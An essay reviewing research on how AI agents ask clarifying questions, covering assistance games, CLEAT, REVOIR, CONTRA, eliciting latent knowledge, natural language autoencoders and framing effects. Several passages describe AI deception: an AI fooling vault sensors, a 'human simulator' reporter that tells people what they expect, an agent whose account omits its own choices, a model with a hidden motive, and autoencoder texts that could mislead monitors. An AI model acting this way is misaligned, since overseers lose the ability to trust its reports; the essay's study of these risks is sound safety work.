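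*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who start without a shared language and play many rounds. In each round, the person has a preference and acts, and the assistant sees the action and responds. They have to learn what the person's actions should mean while also trying to earn rewards. With ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are about 30 billion possible pairs of strategies.

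Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found efficient algorithms whose average reward over many rounds is at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63 percent, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have achieved. They also proved that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a higher percentage unless RP = NP, a claim related to P = NP that most computer scientists believe is false.

The guarantee requires the person to follow a demanding algorithm too. In every round, they must work out a joint plan from all their past preferences and play their part in it. The assistant also has to see the reward after each round, which in practice might mean asking the person to rate every result. The person's preferences may change from round to round, but not in response to what the assistant does. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning faces fundamental limits without this condition, which would fail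 if the assistant's questions changed what the person wanted.

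## Getting language models to ask

Ordinary training gives a language model much less reason to ask questions than an agent in an assistance game has. Human raters read a conversation and rank several possible next replies, and developers train the model to write the kind that raters rank highly. Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this discourages questions. If a user asks about football, a rater may have to compare a full answer about the American game with the question "Which kind of football do you mean?" The answer looks more complete, and the rater never sees the better answer that the question would have led to.

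Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) offered another, guessing that the text models learn from contains few clarifying questions. Their early system, *CLAM*, prompted a model to judge whether a question was ambiguous and, if so, ask about it. In *Clarify When Necessary*, Zhang and Choi (2023) instead simulated what different users might have meant, and had the model ask when those intents varied widely.

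### Rewarding a question for what follows

Zhang, Knox and Choi's remedy is to let the conversation continue before scoring the reply. They took real Google searches, many with several correct answers, and for each answer simulated a user who wanted it. A model wrote six clarifying questions about each search. The simulated users replied to each question according to the answer they wanted, and the model then answered them. A question's score was the share of users who got the answer they wanted. They scored direct answers the same way and let them win ties, to discourage needless questions.

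If users search "When did West Germany win the World Cup?", the answer "1974" satisfies only those who meant that tournament. Asking "Which time?" can satisfy all of them, because each user can then specify the win they meant, for example by replying "the second time".

The table shows how well three small models' answers matched the ones users wanted, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Answers directly | Asks, trained on ratings of single replies | Asks, trained on simulated later turns |
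|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.1 | 28.3 | 32.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24.8 | 30.9 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 7B | 21.1 | 29.5 | 33.9 |

The models in the last two columns asked about every search. Versions that could choose whether to ask did so for 56 to 61 percent of the searches and scored only 24 to 29. The Llama 2 version agreed with people about which searches were ambiguous 54 percent of the time, barely more than the 52 percent expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues argue that it asked only when a reply would help it.

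Asking clarifying questions also raised Llama 2's score on unambiguous searches from 25 to 38. The simulated user knew the answer, so some of that gain may have come from hints in its replies, although the researchers gave no credit when a reply stated the answer outright.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar reward to longer conversations. The researchers took detailed descriptions of photographs, hid 1 to 15 details from each, and rewrote the rest as an ordinary request for a picture. The model, Qwen3-8B, could ask one question per hidden detail, and a simulated user answered only what it asked. The reward was the share of hidden details that appeared in the model's final description.

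Training raised that share from 28 to 78 percent. When the model could not ask anything, it recovered about 14 percent both before and after training, so the improvement came from better questions rather than better guesses. But trained models that could choose when to stop asking stopped too early and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points fewer of the details.

This reward works for pictures because every hidden detail is part of what the user wants. But the file agent could earn it by learning facts that don't affect what it should do. Even when a task succeeds after a question, the agent might have succeeded without asking.

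In *CLEAT* (October 2026), Huang, Zhang and colleagues try to measure the difference a question makes. They start from one point in a conversation, with the user's hidden goal fixed. They run the agent several times after making it ask a particular question, and several times letting it continue without intervention. The question's value to that agent is the difference in average score between the two sets of runs.

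Suppose the file agent succeeds in 8 out of 10 runs when it asks whether to archive or delete, and in 6 out of 10 when it doesn't. The value of the question is the difference in success rate, 0.2. If the agent learns to find the answer in the owner's notes and succeeds in 8 out of 10 runs without asking, the question has no value. The value can be negative if the agent misuses the answer. The standard value of information is never negative because it is defined for an agent that makes the best use of what it learns.

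Huang and colleagues train the agent and a small separate model, the controller, in the same runs. The controller learns to predict the value of a question. Because that value changes as the agent improves, they keep measuring it throughout training. Scores fell by 1 to 7 points when they stopped updating the controller early. After training, the controller asks the question with the highest predicted value, if that value is above zero.

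With the small model Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings tested. On a travel-planning task it scored 64 percent, compared with 50 percent for the next-best method. In telecom customer service its lead was less than one point, smaller than the variation between training runs. Using information gain instead to choose which questions to try in training gave lower scores than CLEAT in all six settings where the researchers compared the two. In two of those settings, it did worse than no guidance.

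CLEAT also showed that an agent can answer correctly without asking about everything it should have. On a set of requests with missing information, the agent answered 48 percent correctly but cleared up every missing point in only 35 percent.

### Estimating the value without training

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published REVOIR, their system for choosing questions by value of information, in September 2026. It needs no special training, because an existing language model plays every part in the calculation. Suppose a user asks who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. REVOIR then goes through these steps:

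1. It proposes five things the user might have meant, such as the 1947 film or the 1994 remake.
2. It scores each intent from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.
3. It writes five possible questions. For each question, it simulates the reply of a user with each intent, updates its belief, and drafts the answer it would then give.
4. It rates these drafts against the possible intents and subtracts a penalty for long messages. The result is the value of asking.
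5. It drafts an answer to give immediately and rates that in the same way. If the user will be able to correct a wrong answer, it simulates the correction too and adds the expected benefit. The result is the value of acting.
6. It asks the best question if asking is worth more than acting. Otherwise it answers.

In step 5, REVOIR roughly estimates the probability of a correction as one minus the probability of the most likely intent. If the file agent were 70 percent sure that the owner meant "archive", the estimated chance of a correction would be 30 percent.

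Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this on ambiguous factual questions with a small Llama model. At one setting, REVOIR asked an average of 4.0 questions when its answer was final and 1.7 when the user could correct it. Users made 1.3 corrections on average, so they still had to step in less often overall. At the strictest limit on message length, however, the total of questions and corrections rose slightly, from 1.9 to 2.2. A simpler method, which asked until it was confident enough, increased its questions from 3.9 to 9.9 when users could correct its mistakes.

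The model's answers improved only modestly with REVOIR. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.49 when it answered directly and 0.54 to 0.57 with REVOIR. A model that had seen the correct answer and put it in its own words scored 0.62.

The gains were larger on ADAPT, a test in which an agent makes breakfast in a simulated kitchen for someone with hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. Each range in the table covers two groups of simulated people. The fine-tuned policy had trained with only the first group.

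| Method | Preferences satisfied | Average number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28–29% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned policy | 43–44% | nearly 10 |
| Always asks | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR, no example profiles | 50–52% | 2 |
| REVOIR, with example profiles | 56–59% | 2 |
| Knows the preferences from the start | 66% | 0 |

REVOIR beat the fine-tuned policy while asking about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an agent that always asked, but only when REVOIR's prompt included profiles of the first group's preferences. The 59 percent figure comes from tests where the person's own profile was among the examples, and the 56 percent figure from tests where it wasn't.

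The results also depended on how REVOIR represented what the person might want. The versions in the table kept a separate probability for each preference. Versions that compared a few complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33 to 36 percent without example profiles, no better than the same language model deciding for itself when to ask. Both kinds of REVOIR used the same rule for deciding when to ask, so a good rule is not enough if the agent's list of possible intents is poor.

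On ADAPT, REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, unlike the ideal assistant that made the pie crust before asking about the filling.

### Questions that change the program

Coding agents can run programs to check whether a question matters. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) do this in their method, *CONTRA*. The agent lists possible questions about a request, each with two plausible answers. It then drops questions unrelated to how the program should behave and those the request already answers.

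For each remaining question, the agent writes three programs based on one answer and three based on the other. It runs all six on the same inputs and keeps the question if the two groups give different outputs for at least one input. An output counts only if at least two of the three programs in a group produce it, so that the agent doesn't mistake a bug in one program for an ambiguity.

Suppose a user asks for a program that sorts a list of names. Asking whether capital letters should come before small ones would pass the test, because the answer determines whether "alice" or "Bob" comes first. The output is the same whether the names belong to people or cities, so asking about that would fail.

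Fang and colleagues tested CONTRA with four coding agents on 419 incomplete requests and 80 complete ones. On average, 45 percent of its questions matched ones the benchmark lists as necessary, and its questions covered 38 percent of those listed. Its score combining the two measures was 41 percent, compared with 27 percent for the best other method.

But the final programs hardly improved. With GPT-5.5, 64.6 percent of CONTRA's programs passed the tests, compared with 64.0 percent for the next-best method. When the researchers simply told GPT-5.5 that it could ask questions, it found only 15 percent of the necessary ones, yet 62.5 percent of its programs passed. Evidently, either it guessed many of the missing requirements correctly or the tests didn't check them.

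CONTRA detects whether an answer would change the output, but not whether the user would care about the change. The file agent could run a similar test on a copy of the owner's folders. The test would flag the choice between archiving and deleting, but it would also flag the choice of name for the archive folder, because both change the result.

Fang and colleagues also built a tool that reports an agent's choices after it has written the code. In their demonstration, a user asks for support for Brotli, a compression format. The report lists the agent's choice to enable every format its software library could detect, instead of only Brotli. On 40 coding tasks, the tool listed 262 such choices, and the agent's own account omitted 116 of them.

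### More reasoning, fewer questions

Language models may ask fewer clarifying questions when they reason longer before replying. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini decide when to ask and varied how much it reasoned. Above a low level of reasoning, it asked very few questions, and its answers did not become reliably more correct. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed similar trends. The researchers think the models used the extra reasoning to try to write a better answer rather than to consider whether they needed more information. All three are small models, so larger ones may behave differently.

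Gemini did well without asking questions by covering several readings in one answer. Asked who played Santa, it listed the actors from four versions of the story, while GPT-5.4-mini named only Edmund Gwenn, from the 1947 film. When Gemini used more than minimal reasoning, its direct answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. It helped that the scoring did not penalise long answers, but a user might well prefer a short list to a question. An agent can't cover several readings this way when it has to act on only one of them, as when the file agent must either keep the files or permanently delete them.

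### What each method needs

Every method must score the result of a question to judge whether it was worth asking. Three get that score from simulated users during training, and two compute it each time the agent considers a question.

| Method | How it scores a question | Simulated user | Extra training | Extra computation when in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Known correct answers | During training | Yes | Little |
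| M R and colleagues | Known hidden details | During training | Yes | None |
| CLEAT | Task results with and without the question | During training, with repeated runs from the same point | Yes | A small controller |
| REVOIR | A language model's estimate | Each time it considers a question | No | 4 to 8 times as much text as ordinary reasoning |
| CONTRA | Whether the answer changes a program's output | None | No | Six programs per question tested |

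Developers who can't retrain the model they use are limited to REVOIR and CONTRA. REVOIR uses extra computation but can save the user some effort. With the small Llama model, it scored about the same as ordinary reasoning (0.537 and 0.541) but asked half as many questions. CONTRA can run fewer checks by choosing a question first and testing only that one. This removed 66 to 96 percent of the checks and changed the combined score by less than 2 points for three of the four agents, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 50 to 36 percent.

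CLEAT's training is the hardest to carry out with real people, because a person cannot answer a question and then continue from the same point as if the agent had never asked. Huang and colleagues also gave the controller a fixed way of listing topics and turning them into questions, so it could not ask about anything outside the list.

### Tests with real people

Only M R and colleagues tested their method with people answering the questions. For REVOIR, nine people read recorded conversations and judged whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases but rejected only 8 of the 18 answers it rejected. Real users might therefore correct REVOIR less often than the simulated user did in the tests. Fang and colleagues left CONTRA's effect on developers to future work.

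M R and colleagues preregistered their study (published the plan in advance) and analysed results from 76 people. Each participant saw a photograph, described it, and answered as many of a model's questions as they wished, up to 15. An image generator then made a picture from the model's final description. Everyone did this three times with the trained model and three times with the untrained one.

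| Average per picture | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken | 8.9 minutes | 7.3 minutes |
| Gain in similarity to the photograph | 0.009 | 0.016 |

The trained model produced closer matches with fewer questions and in less time, but people had to read and write more. Its questions were about 21 words longer than the untrained model's, and people's answers were about 17 words longer, so counting questions would have exaggerated how much effort it saved. The trained model also used about half as much computation, mostly because it reasoned less before each question.

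The gains in similarity were small for both models, perhaps because people's first descriptions were already detailed, typically 74 words long. M R and colleagues measured similarity with software and did not ask participants how satisfied they were.

Both models asked a question every turn until the participant stopped them. The study therefore tested whether the trained model asked better questions, not whether it asked them at the right times. Participants could also look at the photograph to answer a question, whereas the owner of the project files may not have decided what "old" means until the agent asks.

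## Distinctions that have no human words

A model that has learned from far more data than any person has may sort situations in ways that no human language has words for. When it asks a clarifying question in human words, it can ask only which human category a situation falls in, but sometimes the right action depends on a difference within that category.

Suppose a project folder can be in one of four states, all equally likely, and the agent doesn't know which. The right action is worth 10 and a wrong one 0.

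| State | What people call the project | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Finished | Archive |
| 2 | Finished | Delete |
| 3 | Ongoing | Archive |
| 4 | Ongoing | Delete |

If the agent acts without asking, it will be right half the time, so its expected payoff is 5. Suppose it asks whether the project is finished, and the owner truthfully says yes. That rules out states 3 and 4, but states 1 and 2 are still equally likely and call for different actions. The expected payoff is still 5, while an agent that knew the state would get 10. Rephrasing the question doesn't help, because any answer in these terms can only separate states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4.

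The mismatch will usually be only partial. If archiving were right for 80 percent of finished projects and 20 percent of ongoing ones, the same question would raise the expected payoff from 5 to 8, leaving only 2 points out of reach. The agent here has considered every possibility but can't put the difference into words, which is a separate problem from never considering the right reading.

### Would the person care?

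Sometimes the person would care about the distinction if somebody explained it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors. The AI might learn a fact about transistors that no person knows, and use it to corrupt a computer's memory and fool the sensors. An owner who understood this plan would certainly object to it, so there is a right answer, and the only obstacle is explaining the plan to the owner.

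In other cases, the instruction was never specific enough to settle the matter. Christiano and his co-authors contrast a thief who quickly swaps a diamond for a fake with a process that replaces its carbon atoms one by one over many years. Someone who said "keep my diamond safe" probably meant nothing in particular about the second. Explaining the process to them can only prompt them to decide now, because they had no earlier intention to uncover.

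The two cases look the same to the agent because the person has never mentioned the distinction in either. But the agent should treat the answers differently. If the person already had a view, their answer is also evidence about what they meant by earlier instructions. If they have just formed one, the answer is a new instruction and only weak evidence about the earlier ones.

### AlphaGo and the bad move

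Explanation can fail even when the person would care. Arbital lists several things that can go wrong when an AI checks with its user, and one is that the user can't understand the details well enough to assess them. Its example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, trying to explain to a person why a move might be bad. A Go professional would have similar trouble explaining this to an amateur. The user may have to trust the AI blindly, and Arbital argues that checking would then be pointless, so people might as well tell the AI not to do potentially bad things.

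The value-of-information rule supports the first half of this argument, since an answer from someone who can't follow the explanation is little better than a guess. But a ban on everything questionable can also rule out good actions. AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee surprised top players, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) write in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that nobody yet understands the general concept behind it. A program that avoided every move it couldn't justify to a person would probably have played something weaker. The ban makes more sense for the file agent, which can usually leave a folder where it is when in doubt.

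### What a person would believe

A user who can't follow a plan can still ask about things they do understand, such as whether the diamond will be in the vault afterwards. Christiano and his co-authors wanted to know whether an AI could learn to answer such questions honestly.

In the thought experiment, one part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. People then favour the plans whose predicted video looks good, but a plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake also produces a good video. The predictor must somehow represent the swap, or it could not have predicted the video correctly. So the designers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions about them. They train it on easy cases, in which people are sure what happened.

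Two very different reporters could pass this training. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. If the predictor represents what is at each point in space, for example, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports that it is in a robber's bag. A *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as its answer. The two agree on every easy case, but when the AI fools the camera, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If people mislabelled any of the training cases, the simulator would score higher than the translator, because it would copy their mistakes.

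Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would tell the two apart. They considered having a person operate the vault, try to fool the other people watching, and then label what really happened. They also considered having AI assistants teach people more science first. In each case, they could describe a reporter that would pass the training by simulating a better-informed person and still miss tricks beyond that person's understanding. Another idea was to search for the new picture of the world that would best help people predict the videos. But that picture might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "robber", and then people could not use it to answer the question they cared about.

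This is a worst-case argument. Christiano and colleagues showed only that nothing in these schemes rules out a human simulator, not that training would produce one. They also restricted the argument to plain questions with clear answers, so the difficulty arises even when people have all the words they need.

A clarifying question can go wrong in the same way. Suppose developers train the file agent to describe folders in terms that owners accept as accurate. It might learn to describe each folder as the owner imagines it. It would then ask, "May I delete this folder of old drafts?" and leave out the signed contract, because the owner has forgotten it is there. The owner's answer would add almost nothing, since the question already reflected the owner's beliefs.

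### Showing examples or consequences

An agent that has no word for a distinction can try to show it, for example by displaying folders in state 1 beside folders in state 2 and asking the owner which kind to delete. The owner might see the difference the agent has in mind, or might see a different one and answer based on that. An owner looking at a list of files can at least notice a contract among them, but a pattern spread over thousands of small details may contain nothing the owner could notice.

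Describing consequences is more promising. A distinction that people would care about usually matters to them because it affects something else they care about. The agent could tell the owner, "If I delete this folder, you will probably need it again within a year." The owner could then choose without learning what separates state 1 from state 2. In the four-state example, an owner who knew the true result of each action would always choose correctly, which would raise the payoff to 10. An owner who chose correctly 80 percent of the time would raise it to 8.

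This works only if people can recognise the consequences and the agent reports them honestly. The camera video in the vault was also a consequence, and it looked fine. Consequences also can't settle what the owner meant about the slowly replaced diamond, which looks and sells just like the original.

### Coining new words

People who often need to refer to something tend to invent a word for it, as they did with "doomscrolling". Hewitt and colleagues want people and machines to do the same. They expect human and machine concepts to differ even when they seem to match. Researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues argue that an unfamiliar name would have reminded everyone that the machine's concept probably differs from the human one.

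One objection is that existing words are enough, since a long description can pick out almost anything. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but point out how hard it would be to talk if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. Their reply is strongest for concepts that come up often. An agent that needs to ask about a distinction only once could describe it in a paragraph, if the user is willing to read it.

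Naming a concept also doesn't make anyone understand it, as Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge. If the agent calls states 1 and 3 "blick" and asks whether a folder is blick, the owner can't answer until someone teaches them what it means.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested new words on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. They added a word to the model's vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers that represent it, until using the word in a request produced the intended kind of answer, such as flattery. Across seven simple concepts, the new words closed an average of 92 percent of the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples.

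The model could also partly explain the words. It answered a series of questions about what each one meant, and a stronger model condensed the replies into an ordinary English instruction. These instructions closed 83 percent of the gap on average. However, all seven concepts, such as short answers and wrong answers, already had simple English descriptions.

Another concept in the study, closer to a machine's own, was an answer that a stronger model, Gemini, would rate as more probable than a reference answer. Prompts with the new word produced such answers 67 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for prompts with examples instead. People can state this concept in English, but few could recognise it in a text.

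Hewitt, Tafjord and their colleagues trained a new word to produce single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, it offered "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The word also worked on a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose median reply fell from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words *machine-only synonyms*. They should worry anyone who wants machines to ask questions in plain English, because an agent that asked "Would you like a lack answer?" would be using an English word in a sense that another model would follow but its user would not.

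The researchers taught new words to models, not to people. They also prevented the model from writing the new words, so it couldn't have used one in a question.

### Teaching grandmasters

The best evidence that people can learn a machine's concepts comes from chess. Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts in AlphaZero's activations, the numbers its network computes while it evaluates a position. They compared the line of play AlphaZero selected with worse lines it had searched, and looked for a direction in those numbers that consistently separated the two.

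The researchers kept a concept only if examples of it helped an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero play new positions better, and if it fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. The first test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates and the second removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving about 18 in every 1,000.

Each of four grandmasters then tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, they attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. In the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) thank Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave for taking part, but keep their results anonymous.

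| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent to 47 percent. They did better on 8 of the 13 concepts, the same on 3 and worse on 2.

The players never saw a name for any concept. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into pushing a pawn, then brought it back to the square the grandmaster chose. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king just enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmaster had solved none of the four puzzles for this concept beforehand and solved two of the four new ones.

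Schut and colleagues struggled to put the concept into words. They described it as a combination of known ideas in unfamiliar positions, and warned that this might not capture it fully. They noted that describing a new concept in ordinary language makes it resemble old ones, and that a truly novel concept may need its own term.

The study is small, and working through AlphaZero's solutions may just have encouraged the players to look for stranger moves. Puzzles based on concepts they had not studied would have helped test this. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. According to the preprint, players often mentioned that move in their notes and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned.

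Even if the concepts did get through, the method would be hard to use for clarifying questions. It required dozens of puzzles and some of the best chess players in the world, and the owner of the project files won't go through that much training to answer a question. AlphaZero also supplied the right answers in chess, whereas a person asked what an instruction meant would have to learn the concept and then supply the answer themselves.

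### Will minds converge?

Perhaps agents will seldom need such lessons, because minds that learn about the same world tend to arrive at similar concepts. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* offers some support for this. Researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the trained network's activations, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game and its training didn't reward it for playing like a person.

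Schut and colleagues found signs that the same program, AlphaZero, also has concepts of its own. They fed it 17,184 positions from its own games and the same number from human games, and measured how many independent dimensions its activations filled for each set. In one late layer, the activations filled 8,269 dimensions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5 percent. The researchers treat these counts as a rough proxy for the number of concepts. The counts are consistent with AlphaZero having most human concepts and some of its own, but they can't show how far the two sets overlap.

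Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap to widen as machines improve. A machine that outperforms people at a task can do something they don't yet know how to do, so it probably has concepts they lack. Christiano and colleagues made a similar guess about language models, whose internal workings they found partly recognisable and partly alien.

Convergence seems a reasonable hope for clearing out folders, since language models learn most of what they know about offices from text that people wrote. It is a weaker hope in the fields where machines far surpass people, which are also where people are least able to check a machine's answers.

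### Translating a model's internal states

Researchers have also tried to translate a model's activations into English without relying on the model's ordinary output. One approach is to train a model to imitate explanations that researchers can already produce by other means, as in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). Those other methods then limit what the model learns to report.

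*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a method that doesn't need ready-made explanations of what activations mean. One copy of a model turns an activation into a short English text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. For three Claude models, the texts preserved 60 to 80 percent of the variation in the activations.

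The texts can reveal things the model has not written. While Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the texts showed that it planned to end the second line with "rabbit". When the researchers edited the text to mention a mouse and used the difference to alter the model's activations, the rhyme changed about half the time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes a test on a model that the company had deliberately trained to have a hidden motive. Auditors discovered the motive in 12 to 15 percent of attempts with the tool and in less than 3 percent without it.

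None of these results shows the method recovering a concept that people lack, since people already have words for rabbits and motives. The method's design probably works against recovering one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, then penalised texts that differed too much from what the first copy had learned to write. This keeps the English readable, but a concept with no English name would presumably be roughly approximated, lost in the 20 to 40 percent that the text doesn't preserve, or expressed in ordinary words with a private meaning.

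A good reconstruction can't rule out the last of these. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proved that the reconstruction score stays the same if the two copies consistently swap the meanings of words. If one copy wrote "cat" for every dog and the other read "cat" as dog, they would still reconstruct the activations accurately, but a person reading the text would be misled. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, make the related philosophical argument that a text can identify an internal state without truly describing it, much as a number plate identifies a car.

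Denamganaï also tested how much a reader learns from the texts, using versions of the tool for two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. A language model acting as the reader had to pick the true account of a conversation from several similar false ones. A score of 0 meant the evidence didn't help, and 100 meant a perfect ranking. The reader scored 12 for Qwen and about 25 for Gemma when given the translated activations, and 92 to 100 when given the conversation itself. Private meanings don't explain the poor results, because the reader scored lower for Qwen, whose pair had developed no private conventions, than for Gemma, whose pair had developed some.

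In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (November 2026), Bazzani and Mossing reduced the method's false claims and improved its performance on auditing tasks, partly by reading several layers and positions at once. But they found that long training could make some auditing results worse.

Another of Denamganaï's tests comes closest to the problem of asking about what only the machine represents. Models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and the English translation of their activations had to show whether the hint had caused the answer. A simple statistical probe could detect this in the activations, but the translations never mentioned the hint, even though its effect is easy to describe in English. A tool that misses such facts is unlikely to be reliable about distinctions people have no words for.

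## How the wording of a question shapes the answer

The way the agent words a clarifying question can change the owner's answer, even when the owner understands every word. Psychologists call this a *framing effect* when the question's content stays the same. Some framing effects are large and easy to reproduce, while others became famous on much weaker evidence.

### Lives saved and lives lost

In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave students a problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Another group of 155 had the same choice described in terms of deaths, between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a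 two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72 percent chose the certain option, compared with 22 percent in the second. If the groups were alike, at least half of the students would have switched their choice if given the other version.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by proposing that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and tend to avoid risks when choosing between gains but take them when choosing between losses. Describing the options by how many people are saved makes 600 deaths the starting point, while describing them by how many die makes it zero deaths. They saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known experiments with thousands of people, found the effect again, though it was smaller. The file agent could describe the same plan as keeping 60 of 400 files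 or as deleting 340 of them, and the owner might agree to the first and refuse the second.

Splitting a decision into several questions can also change the result. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices. Most preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25 percent chance of $1,000, and most preferred a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. Combined, these choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The opposite choices give a 25 percent chance of winning $250 and a 75 percent chance of losing $750, which is $10 better whether the person wins or loses, but only 3 percent of people made them. When 86 other people saw the two combinations side by side, all of them chose the better one. An agent that asks a series of small questions could similarly get answers that combine badly. The owner might agree to delete the drafts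 because the final versions exist, and later agree to delete the final versions, thinking the drafts still exist.

### Preferences made on the spot

The students may have had no preference about the disease programmes until somebody asked. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had found a similar puzzle in the early 1970s using pairs of bets, one likely to win a small prize and the other less likely to win a larger one. People often chose the safer bet but set a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic and Lichtenstein came to think that people often construct a preference when they have to express it, and that choosing and pricing draw their attention to different things.

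Tversky and Kahneman mention an unpublished study by Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Lichtenstein about an imaginary vaccine that would cut the risk of a disease from 20 to 10 percent. People found the vaccine less attractive when it was described as working in half of all cases than when it was described as giving full protection against one of two equally common strains.

In the same way, an owner who has never thought about whether to keep the old project files might decide differently if the agent asked a different question.

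### Leading questions

Wording can also affect how people answer questions about facts, such as whether a project has finished. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going. Nine students were asked about the speed when the cars "hit" each other, and four other groups of nine got the verb "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted" instead. The average estimate ranged from 31.8 mph for "contacted" to 40.8 mph for "smashed". The true speeds seemed to matter less, since the students put one 20 mph crash at 37.7 mph and one 40 mph crash at 36.1 mph.

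In a second experiment, 150 students watched one film. A week later, Loftus and Palmer asked whether they had seen any broken glass, although the film showed none. Of the 50 students who had been asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed", 16 said yes, compared with 7 of the 50 whose question used "hit" and 6 of the 50 who had not been asked about speed. Loftus and Palmer concluded that the verb had probably altered the students' memory of the crash.

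The effect on speed has not held up well. *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?* (Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg, 2024) reports a study in which 1,204 people watched a crash video. Their speed estimates showed no overall difference between "smashed" and "hit", or even between "smashed" and "contacted". The paper also lists several earlier failures to find the effect. Participants were not questioned again a week later, so whether the broken-glass result holds is still unresolved.

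There is better support for the broader claim that misleading information can change what people report. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus, repeated a 1978 experiment by Loftus, using a crash video made in the game Grand Theft Auto and statements attributed to other witnesses. FORRT's *Semantic integration of verbal information into a visual memory*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the attempt as successful because misled participants reported the correct sign less often than the others. The file agent's designers should therefore worry less about a single vivid verb than about a question like "When did this project finish?", which implies that the project has finished.

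### Three versions of one question

A clarifying question can steer the answer through the options it lists, their order, the default if nobody replies, its assumptions and what it leaves out. The table shows these in three versions of a question about the project files.

| Question | Options listed, in order | If the owner doesn't reply | Takes for granted | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Should I archive the old project files or delete them?" | Archive, delete | Nothing happens | All the old files should get the same treatment | Leaving some files where they are |
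| "I'll delete the old project files at six. Would you rather I archived them?" | Delete, archive | The agent deletes the files | The agent knows which files are old | That deletion is permanent |
| "Which of the files you no longer need should I delete first?" | None, apart from what to delete first | Nothing happens | The owner doesn't need the files and wants them gone | Archiving |

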